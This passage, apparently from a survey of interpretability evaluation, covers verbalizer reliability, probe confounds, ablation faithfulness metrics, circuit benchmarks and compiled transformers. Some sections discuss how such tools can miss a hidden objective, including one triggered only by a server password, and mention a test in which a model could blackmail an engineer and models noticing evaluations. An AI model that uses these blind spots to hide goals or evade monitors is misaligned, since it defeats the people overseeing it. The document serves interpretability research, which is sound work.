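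In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one openly released system by giving its reconstructor two descriptions and checking which one produced an activation closer to the real one. When the alternative described a different conversation, the right description produced the closer activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", the original did so only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance.

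Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, which it often isn't. If a claim was already false before it was altered, the judge had no good reason to prefer either version, and such pairs would pull the result towards 50%. But the judge also had an easier task than a human reader would, because it had the real activation to compare with.

The best evidence in favour of these systems comes from interventions. In the couplet about a rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing every reference to the rabbit rhyme to a mouse one. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd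 number in the user message. The model usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, it gave odd numbers far more often. Steering might only have promoted the word "mouse" in the first experiment, but the edited text in the second contains no odd numbers. The second result is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

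These experiments support the claim that the model uses the information in the description, but they do not establish whether the label is correct. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in the reward experiment affects the choice of number, but argue that this state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the steering in the same way. They make the same objection to the evidence on test recognition. Descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tends to reduce these mentions. A state that encodes "this prompt looks artificial" would produce both results.

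The central difficulty for a laboratory looking for a hidden objective is that checking a description against the transcript can catch invented details about the text but not an invented motive. The advice to trust themes and repeated statements is also based on statements about the text, and nobody has shown that it holds for statements about the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that a verbalizer may also work out roughly what the input was and then infer a likely explanation from it, a problem that recent studies found to be severe and common among activation verbalizers. For example, if a transcript looks staged, "the model suspects a test" could be the verbalizer's own inference from the text.

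Missing statements are also hard to interpret. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that a readout may fail because of the decoder's limits rather than because the information is absent. For example, in Anthropic's results from a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's written reasoning did. The team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

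### Three proposed standards and the topic-detecting probe

Researchers published several proposals in 2026 for the criteria an interpretability finding should meet. The topic-detecting probe is a fair test of these proposals because its only fault was its label.

Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim "A high score means that the model is deceiving someone" is falsifiable, because a high score on one honest conversation about fraud would count against it, but somebody has to test such a conversation. Reproducibility in the everyday sense would not reveal the probe's error, because a second team with the same transcripts would train a probe that makes the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues mean something stricter, that an interpretation should still hold on inputs unlike the training data, and the probe fails that standard. They mention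 a similar real case, in which a "refusal" feature found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. Testing the probe's predictions would also reveal the error, as soon as someone used it to predict lies about software.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade methods on a ladder of five tiers, called TRUST, each needing stronger independent evidence than the one before:

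1. The model performs well across important subgroups, and the method's output matches the model's reasoning and is useful for a stated task.
2. Independent experts check the output, preferably without knowing which items the method picked out.
3. The output is stable under small changes and means the same thing to everyone who relies on it.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where the right answer is known.
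5. Someone acts on the output, and the result confirms it.

Their worked example comes from biology, where a method called the iterative random forest picks out genes that may act together. Heart specialists reviewed its choices blind, mixed with middle-ranking and random combinations. A laboratory could test its probe the same way by giving reviewers high-scoring, middling and random transcripts without the scores. If the transcripts came from the original two sources, the reviewers' judgments would match the probe's scores and the error would go unnoticed. If they came from the laboratory's software tasks, the reviewers would find lies that the probe had scored low. The probe would easily pass the stability requirement, because it detects finance very consistently, but it would almost certainly fail when tested on dozens of varied tasks.

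Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal validity, and whether people can understand and use the result. Only theirs, of the three proposals, gives specific advice for probes, including a search for confounding factors in the data used to fit them, which would reveal the recipes.

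Their causal tests include a measure of specificity, the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the behaviour of interest:

specificity = |effect on deception| / (sum of |effects| on deception and the control behaviours)

Suppose removing the probe's direction lowers the rate of deception by 2 percentage points and the rate at which the model mentions money by 18. Specificity is then 2/20, or 0.1, which is a poor score. If the team had instead chosen politeness as its control behaviour, and politeness had changed by 0.5 points, the same probe would have scored 2/2.5, or 0.8. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, but in this example the choice of controls matters more than the choice of threshold.

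All three proposals can catch this probe, but only if someone tests it on conversations that involve finance without deception or deception without finance. Such testing is easy once someone has thought of finance. The best protection against a confounder nobody has thought of is variety, which favours Sanchez and Yu's demand for dozens of tasks over any single well-designed test.

The top TRUST tier is the hardest to apply to a release decision. It requires the method's output to identify something people can act on and then check, such as a gene to switch off or a batch of training data to inspect. A reading of "no sign of a hidden objective" identifies nothing of this kind, so a laboratory can test such a reading only on models that it already knows have a hidden objective.

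## Ablation tests: whether an explanation matches the computation

An SAE label or a verbalizer's description interprets one activation at a time. A circuit is a larger claim that certain components carry out a behaviour and the rest of the model hardly matters to it. Researchers can test this claim in any model, without planting anything in it, by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. This ablation test produces a faithfulness score, which is the usual evidence for a circuit.

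### Three ways to remove an activation

Suppose a team wants to know how a model reports test results. The prompt contains a log of failed software tests and ends with "The tests have". The team believes that twelve attention heads find the result in the log and move it to the last token. It scores the model by subtracting the logit of "passed" from the logit of "failed". Logits are the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. The full model scores 4.0, so it assigns "failed" about 55 times the probability of "passed".

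The team prepares a replacement for every activation outside the circuit, then runs the model on the same prompt again. As each layer computes its outputs, the team's code swaps in the replacements for that layer. The twelve heads still compute as usual, though from partly altered inputs. If the team is right, the score should stay close to 4.0.

Zero ablation replaces each number with 0. This is simple, but 0 has no special meaning inside a model. If a component outputs about 10 on every prompt, later layers have adapted to that value, and changing it to 0 may disrupt calculations unrelated to test results.

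Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, such as a few hundred logs, half failures and half passes. The component that always outputs 10 still outputs 10. One that outputs 5 for a failure and −5 for a pass now outputs 0, which conveys neither result.

Resample ablation takes the replacement value from a run on another prompt, called the donor. If the donor's log shows that the tests passed, the second component outputs −5, so later layers receive false information rather than no information.

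Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. Keeping the constant information is usually an advantage. All the logs are in English and all the prompts need the same kind of word next, so the team can study how the model picks "failed" without also explaining its grammar.

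The team also has to choose between node ablation and edge ablation. Node ablation replaces a component's output for everything downstream. Edge ablation replaces it only on the connection (edge) to one receiving component, so a circuit can include a head's connection to one later head and exclude its connections to all the others.

### Turning the result into a score

Even a fully ablated model gets some score, so researchers usually measure a circuit from that baseline:

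faithfulness = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Here m is the behaviour score. Its value is m(M) for the full model, m(C) with only the circuit kept, and m(0) with everything ablated. The figures below are invented and are for the same twelve heads and prompts.

| | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, m(M) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit kept, m(C) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything ablated, m(0) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
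| Faithfulness | 2.9 / 3.5 = 83% | 2.4 / 5.0 = 48% |

Both columns are correct. Under mean ablation, the rest of the model carries almost no information about the result. Under resample ablation, it pushes towards "passed", but the twelve heads outweigh it, since 1.4 is still above zero. A team that counted only correct answers would therefore see no difference between the columns.

Completeness reverses the test. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it, the team ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

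completeness = (m(M without C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

The best completeness score is 0, despite the name. If the model still scores 2.6 after mean ablation of the twelve heads, completeness is 2.1 / 3.5, or 60%. A circuit can have both 83% faithfulness and 60% completeness because a model may have two routes to the same answer.

The whole model would score perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness, so researchers also require a circuit to be minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. The strict test is to remove each head in turn and check that the score falls, but many papers just report the circuit's size. Arora and colleagues applied all three standards to a task where Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents … are". A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

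### The circuit for indirect object identification

Kevin Wang and colleagues published the best-known circuit in a language model in 2023. Its 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small perform indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the recipient's name, "Mary". Wang's team reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

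Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Wang's team had used mean ablation on nodes and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit needed it. Resample ablation and ablating at every position each gave lower scores, while edge ablation gave much higher ones. Ablating edges at specific positions, which most closely matches the circuit as specified, gave a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means the ablated model favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation disables components that work against the right answer. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

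The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging each one's scores first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Wang's team had used that method. On individual prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect where the full model has almost no preference and the calculation divides by a number near zero.

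Similar shifts appeared in two other published circuits. One of these circuits recalls which of three sports a player plays. When everything was mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. It was never right when everything was resample-ablated, because each donor prompt named a player of a different sport.

A later paper, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), compared keeping only the chosen edges with the more common practice of keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest increase in the largest model. Cutting at the level of edges therefore lowered the score here, whereas it had raised the score for IOI. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a reader who sees "87% faithful" cannot tell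 whether a stricter test would raise or lower that score.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts are to be expected because "faithful" does not specify a measurement. They study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input, but the same problem arises for circuits.

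Suppose a model refuses a loan with probability 0.90. Explanation A attributes the refusal to the applicant's income. The probability is 0.85 when income is the only input and 0.80 when income is removed. Explanation B attributes the refusal to missed payments, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30. One standard criterion, sufficiency, measures how little the probability falls when only the cited information remains, and it favours A. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the probability falls when that information is removed, and it favours B. Faithfulness and completeness are the corresponding criteria for circuits.

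Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In the IOI tests, Miller and colleagues varied the comparisons by changing the replacement activations, and varied how results were combined by changing the order of averaging. They judged the model's response by the logit difference throughout. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the purpose of an explanation can justify some of these choices. For example, US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and that rule determines some of the choices in testing those reasons but leaves others open.

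Miller and colleagues reach a similar view about circuits. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits a researcher who assumes the model will produce a name and wants to explain only how it picks the right one. On this view, the 83% and the 48% measure different things, and a team has to decide which it wants to measure before it sees the numbers.

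### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Testing circuits with the same method at least makes them comparable. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) sets a common test for methods that find circuits automatically. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB, scored on test data the entrants could not see.

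Each method ranks a model's components or edges by importance. The benchmark then uses the ranking to build nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It resample-ablates everything outside each circuit and plots faithfulness against circuit size. Its main measure of whether a circuit behaves like the model is the area between this curve and a line at 100% faithfulness. A perfect method scores 0, and random rankings score about 0.7.

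On IOI, the best methods score between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four language models, and on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B the best score is 0.00. The best methods do worse on harder questions, scoring 0.18 for Llama on the more difficult of two sets of school science questions. A method's score can also vary widely between models. One method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen 2.5, which is not far from random.

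The benchmark's other measure is the area under the curve, where higher is better, so circuits that outperform the model score higher than circuits that match it. One method scored 3.20 on IOI in Gemma 2, whereas matching the model at every size would give about 1. This measure may help with improving a model's answers, but it is the wrong target for learning how the model behaves.

Newer methods have continued to improve. Arora and colleagues found that RelP, which takes little compute to estimate each neuron's effect, was the best method of its kind on the benchmark. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report circuits that score better on the distance measure than a recent competitor's published circuits. They also criticise the measure for giving circuits with around half the model as much weight as those with 1 or 2%, since nearly any ranking recovers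 the behaviour with half the model.

A laboratory should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the scores near zero, because the largest model in the competition has 8 billion parameters and the tasks have short answers that researchers know in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds that benchmarks such as MIB score how well a method locates a circuit, while explaining what the circuit's parts do still mostly requires human analysis and has hardly any benchmarks. A method could therefore score 0.00 even if nobody knows what any head in the circuit does.

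### From a preserved behaviour to an explanation

A high faithfulness score supports the statement "these components preserve the behaviour when we ablate the rest". People who cite it usually want to conclude "this is how the model does it". That conclusion needs several further premises:

- The replacement activations remove information without otherwise disturbing the model.
- The circuit does the same work during the test as in an ordinary run.
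- A different circuit would not have passed equally well.
- The prompts cover the cases that matter.

#### Replacement activations

All three kinds of ablation can put a model into states it never reaches on its own. For example, mean ablation can set a component to 0 when it normally outputs 5 or −5. Resample ablation uses only values that some prompt produced, but it mixes values from different prompts, so one head may carry a failure while its neighbour carries a pass. The circuit's own components then compute from these mixed inputs.

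Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this gives the wrong circuit a higher faithfulness score. They took known circuits, swapped some of their components for others, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse at giving the right or expected answers on new prompts. For one task, completing a span of years with a later year, 4.4% of pairs were misranked under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the misranked pairs under zero ablation, the circuit with higher faithfulness did about 26 percentage points worse on average.

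The jump overstates the problem. Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by its answers under resample ablation, so part of the 53.4% reflects only a disagreement between zero and resample ablation. Their results are stronger evidence when the score also uses resample ablation. Among circuits from four automatic methods, the score still ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. They then took 100 persistent errors and restored selected activations from the ordinary run. This reversed 96 of the errors, so the altered inputs were evidently part of the cause.

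#### Backups and dormant pathways

Some components do nothing until others stop working. In GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If a researcher ablates these heads, backup name movers take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so removing Suzy's throw would not reveal that it caused the damage.

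In GPT-2, ablating the primary name movers alone lowered the score by 0.14, while ablating the backups lowered it by 0.74, so the standby heads misleadingly looked about five times as important as the active ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held later components at their values from the ordinary run, so that they could not react to the ablation, the primaries' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. But this fix puts the model in another state that never occurs naturally, with later heads behaving as if nothing had been ablated.

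Compensation distorts completeness scores because backup heads keep the behaviour going after the circuit is ablated. It can also distort faithfulness scores. A circuit made up only of backup heads might score well, even though those heads are mostly inactive in ordinary use, because the test ablates the primary heads and this activates the backups.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a related illusion, which affects interventions on a direction and not on a whole component. A tiny network shows how it works. The input x is either 1 or −1. Unit *u* copies x, unit *v* also copies x, and unit *w* is 0 on every input. The output is

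y = u + 2w

so the network works entirely through *u*, and nothing reads *v*. A researcher suspects that the network represents x along the direction that weights *v* and *w* equally. To test this, the researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces only the part of the activation along that direction with the part from a run on x = −1. This changes *v* from 1 to 0 and *w* from 0 to −1. The output becomes 1 + 2(−1) = −1, exactly what the network gives for x = −1.

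The network does not normally use this direction, even though the experiment appears completely successful. The patch used the information in *v* to switch on *w*, a dormant pathway. Replacing *v* and *w* one at a time as whole units would have exposed the error, because neither replacement changes the output. Steering with a probe's direction or an SAE feature carries the same risk, so a successful steering experiment does not by itself prove that the model uses that direction.

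#### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass too, which is the identifiability problem again. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt gives a sequence of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to supply the next word. They varied how common the words were across five conditions and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

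These circuits were good by the usual standards. Each one outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit cut accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. But in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, and the three did the task about equally well.

The random baselines are useful, and many papers could add them with little effort, but they are easy to outperform. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the edges without requiring them to connect, so many of the random circuits may have had no working path from input to output. Outperforming them shows that a circuit does something, not that it is the only one that does.

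Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the differences between the circuits reflect different mechanisms for rare and common words. For example, edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits helped almost as much with common words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In those models, the circuits for one rule did not help with the other. In the Pythia models above the smallest size, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. The models therefore probably use a common mechanism, but a single extraction mixes it with edges that would not appear in another run.

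#### The choice of prompts

An ablation test checks an explanation only on the prompts it includes. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness for IOI sentences with the two names in one order than in the other, even though all the sentences came from the same 15 templates. Real software logs vary far more than these sentences, so a circuit found on short logs may not be the one the model uses after three hours of work on a failing build.

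### Stricter interventions and several metrics

People who rely on ablation can accept most of this and still defend the method. Their best reply is that researchers learned about backups and rival circuits from more careful interventions, so the weakness of a test is a reason to use one of the several better tests available.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the role that an explanation assigns to each part of a circuit. It swaps in activations that should make no difference if the explanation is right. If a head carries the fact that the tests failed, its activation from any other log with failed tests should work just as well. If it carries the project's name instead, the swap may change the answer. A full version is often impractical because it has to treat every path through the model separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the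 number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verification to find circuits. Verification proves a property for every input in a defined region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. The result therefore doesn't depend on which prompts someone chose within that region, although somebody still has to choose the region.

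Another approach is to train the model to handle missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which was trained on text with many masked words and so learned a representation for "no information at this position". Masking a word in a test therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. This covers missing input words but not missing internal activations, and it doesn't help a laboratory that has already trained its model in the ordinary way.

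The easiest improvement is to report more than one number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a measure of specificity, which is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks. If removing the twelve heads destroys 90% of the preference for "failed" but also 70% of the model's ability at addition and grammar, the net figure is 20%, and the heads are probably general-purpose parts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting results for the worst prompts as well as the average. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that most of the extractions share. If a circuit does well on all of these under both mean and resample ablation, its score is unlikely to be due to chance or a convenient choice of method.

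### What 83% would tell the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory with the clean result adds a second line to its report: "A circuit of twelve heads explains how the model reports failed tests, with 83% faithfulness." The figure supports the narrow claim that, on logs like those in the test and with average activations everywhere else, these heads are enough to produce most of the model's preference for "failed". If the circuit also had low completeness and good specificity, the team could expect damage to the heads to make the model's reports less reliable. It would also be sensible to check the heads if a later version began to misreport its tests.

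Scores can exceed 100%, and errors on different prompts can cancel, so a score of 83% does not mean that the team has understood 83% of the mechanism.

Even a faithfulness score of 100% would provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a hidden objective. Suppose a component makes the model pursue one only when the model has the password to a live server. None of the test logs contains a password, so the component's activation is about the same on all of them, and replacing it with an average or a donor's value changes nothing. The circuit can therefore omit the component without losing faithfulness. Mean and resample ablation would also miss an objective that is active on every prompt, because they preserve whatever is constant. The objective would keep influencing the model throughout the test without appearing in the circuit. Zero ablation would remove it along with everything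 else that is constant, so nobody could tell which loss had changed the output.

The score is just as narrow, because it compares "failed" with "passed" at a single token. An objective that affected which files the model edited an hour later would not change the score. To look for the objective by ablation, the team would need prompts on which the objective acts and a score that it affects, and they would need a fairly good idea of what the objective is to choose them.

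## Compiled transformers: models whose algorithm is known

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from ordinary language models, but nobody could check whether the circuits were correct, because there is no independent record of the algorithms those models use. A compiled transformer's weights are built from a known program, so researchers can check any tool's explanation of the model against that program.

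### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, so *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation of its 3,510 transistors can run old video games.

Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Each transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two bits, that some games need while starting and others don't. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are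 specific to Donkey Kong, and researchers who ablate a transformer's components one by one might make the same mistake.

Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence others found some real links and missed others. The methods recovered some true facts, including the chip's clock signal, but nothing close to the explanation an engineering student could give. Without that explanation for comparison, the false findings would have looked as good as the true ones.

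Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, but they argue that researchers should try a method on a simple processor first, because a method that cannot explain the processor is unlikely to explain a brain.

### From a program to a set of weights

In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language for calculations that a transformer can carry out. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues present a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers.

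A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. It can change each entry of a sequence separately, as an MLP does. It can also move information between positions, as an attention head does, using two instructions. The first, `select`, compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The second, `aggregate`, averages a sequence over the marked positions.

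This program calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x it works as follows:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions averaged | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
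| 4 | x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr represents it as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation separately, so `is_x` becomes an MLP, and `select` and `aggregate` together become one attention head. It then assigns each component to a layer late enough that its inputs have been computed, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes the weight matrices.

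The compiled model has two layers and a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first layer's attention does nothing, because the program doesn't use attention until the second layer. The first MLP writes 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". In the second layer, an attention head gives equal weight to every position up to the current one and averages their `is_x` values. At the third token, the weights are 1/3 each and the values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` dimension. The second MLP does nothing.

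Attention heads normally produce graded weights, so Tracr multiplies the scores used to compute them by 100. The positions that `select` marked then share the weight almost equally, and the others get practically none.

### What the answer key contains

For a compiled model, a researcher knows what each dimension of the residual stream encodes, which component writes it, which components read it, and which components do nothing. A circuit-discovery method applied to the running-fraction model should return the first MLP, the head in the second layer, and the connections they use. If the result also includes the second MLP, that is an error.

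The key can also show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations after the first layer to detect whether the current token is "x". Two dimensions carry this information, one from the input and one from the MLP. A probe that relies on the input dimension will be 100% accurate, but the attention head averages only the MLP's dimension. The compiled model's labeled weights show this directly, whereas in an ordinary model the researcher would need careful interventions to discover it.

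Writing RASP programs is slow, which limited how many test models researchers had. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs with their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

Compiled transformers need to be checked against their source programs, because Tracr translates some valid RASP programs incorrectly. Thurnherr and Scheurer's pipeline compares each program with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, then repeats the comparison with the compiled transformer. Without the second comparison, an evaluation could penalize a tool for correctly describing a model that Tracr compiled incorrectly.

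### Weights that training would not produce

Compiled models are much easier to interpret than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable also has its own dimensions, so an SAE has nothing to separate, whereas concepts in trained models seem to share dimensions.

A tool can therefore score well on compiled models by learning patterns specific to the compiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained a network to recover each program from the compiled model's weights. On 1,000 new models, 73% of the programs it produced computed the same function as the original. This result may not carry over to trained models, since Thurnherr and Riesen warn that trained weights are dense and unstructured, unlike the sparse weights of compiled models. Their network was also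 about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiled.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position to which a token could move, whereas the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. The compressed model was more realistic, but the original algorithm no longer correctly described how it worked.

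### Strict interchange intervention training

The key stays accurate only if training controls the model's internal computation as well as its answers. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did this for the 86 small "semi-synthetic" transformers in *INTERPBENCH*. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit found in GPT-2.

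Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2022. It uses a compiled model H as the pattern for a new transformer T. Researchers decide in advance which part of T will do the job of each component V in H, and call that part Π(V). During training, both models process a base input *b*, but the activation of V in H, and of Π(V) in T, comes from a run on a source input *s*. This is the same operation as resample ablation. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

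L₁ = Σ Loss( H(b; V ← s), T(b; Π(V) ← s) )

In the running-fraction model, let *b* be x, a, c, x and let *s* be a, x, x, a. The model normally outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 for *b*. If its `is_x` values are replaced with those from *s*, which are 0, 1, 1, 0, the compiled model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new transformer must output these same four numbers when the activation of its matching MLP comes from *s*.

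This loss never intervenes on components outside the planned circuit, so it can miss ones that affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in a single component, *a*. Suppose the network also has components p = x and q = −x, and outputs a + p + q. The output is always right because *p* and *q* cancel. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, replacing *a* gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the pattern requires, so L₁ is zero. But replacing *p* alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. Since the key omits *p*, a tool that correctly reported its effect on the output would be marked wrong.

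Strict interchange intervention training adds a loss for each component U outside the circuit:

L₂ = Σ Loss( y_b, T(b; U ← s) )

Here y_b is the correct output for the base input. Replacing U should not change the output, so L₂ would penalise the 8 in the example. Another loss, which Geiger's method also used, keeps the transformer's answers correct when nobody intervenes.

The repair had its intended effect. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without L₂, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With L₂, replacing any one of these components changed the output at most 9% of the time in the 16 main models, and in most cases never.

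However, this answer key is less certain than a compiler's. L₂ allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, and zero ablation removes that constant. In one model, zeroing an outside component changed the output 75% of the time in the median case, although mean ablation had no effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. Most of the affected components were nearly constant, which suggests that zero ablation caused the effect, but a few remain unexplained.

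### Five discovery methods on 16 models

In 2024 Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and removes those that make little difference. One version of subnetwork probing learns which components of the model to keep, and another learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages gradients along a path between two inputs to get a better estimate.

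ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing at identifying circuit components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier researchers had compared the two methods on circuits that people had found by hand, and could not tell which was better. Those circuits are a poor standard for judging these methods. Gupta and colleagues checked the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it.

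EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The semi-synthetic models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they passed every intervention test. A method that depends on gradients would perform poorly on such models even if it worked well on ordinary ones, so the benchmark may partly explain EAP's poor results.

### Later tests on the same models

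*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that suspicion. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP-IG had the highest median score, with EAP close behind, but ACDC ranked first when the scoring counted every possible cut-off instead of ten fixed circuit sizes.

Both scores are versions of AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it. A high AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is small. Suppose a model has 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 15 wrong connections first and the 15 right ones next. Each right connection still outranks 232 of the 247 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a researcher who kept the top 15 connections would have none of the circuit.

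Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their own method, a neural network trained on models with known circuits. Its median AUROC was 0.946, but when it could keep no more connections than the true circuit has, only about 53% of those it kept belonged to that circuit, and it found about 46% of the circuit.

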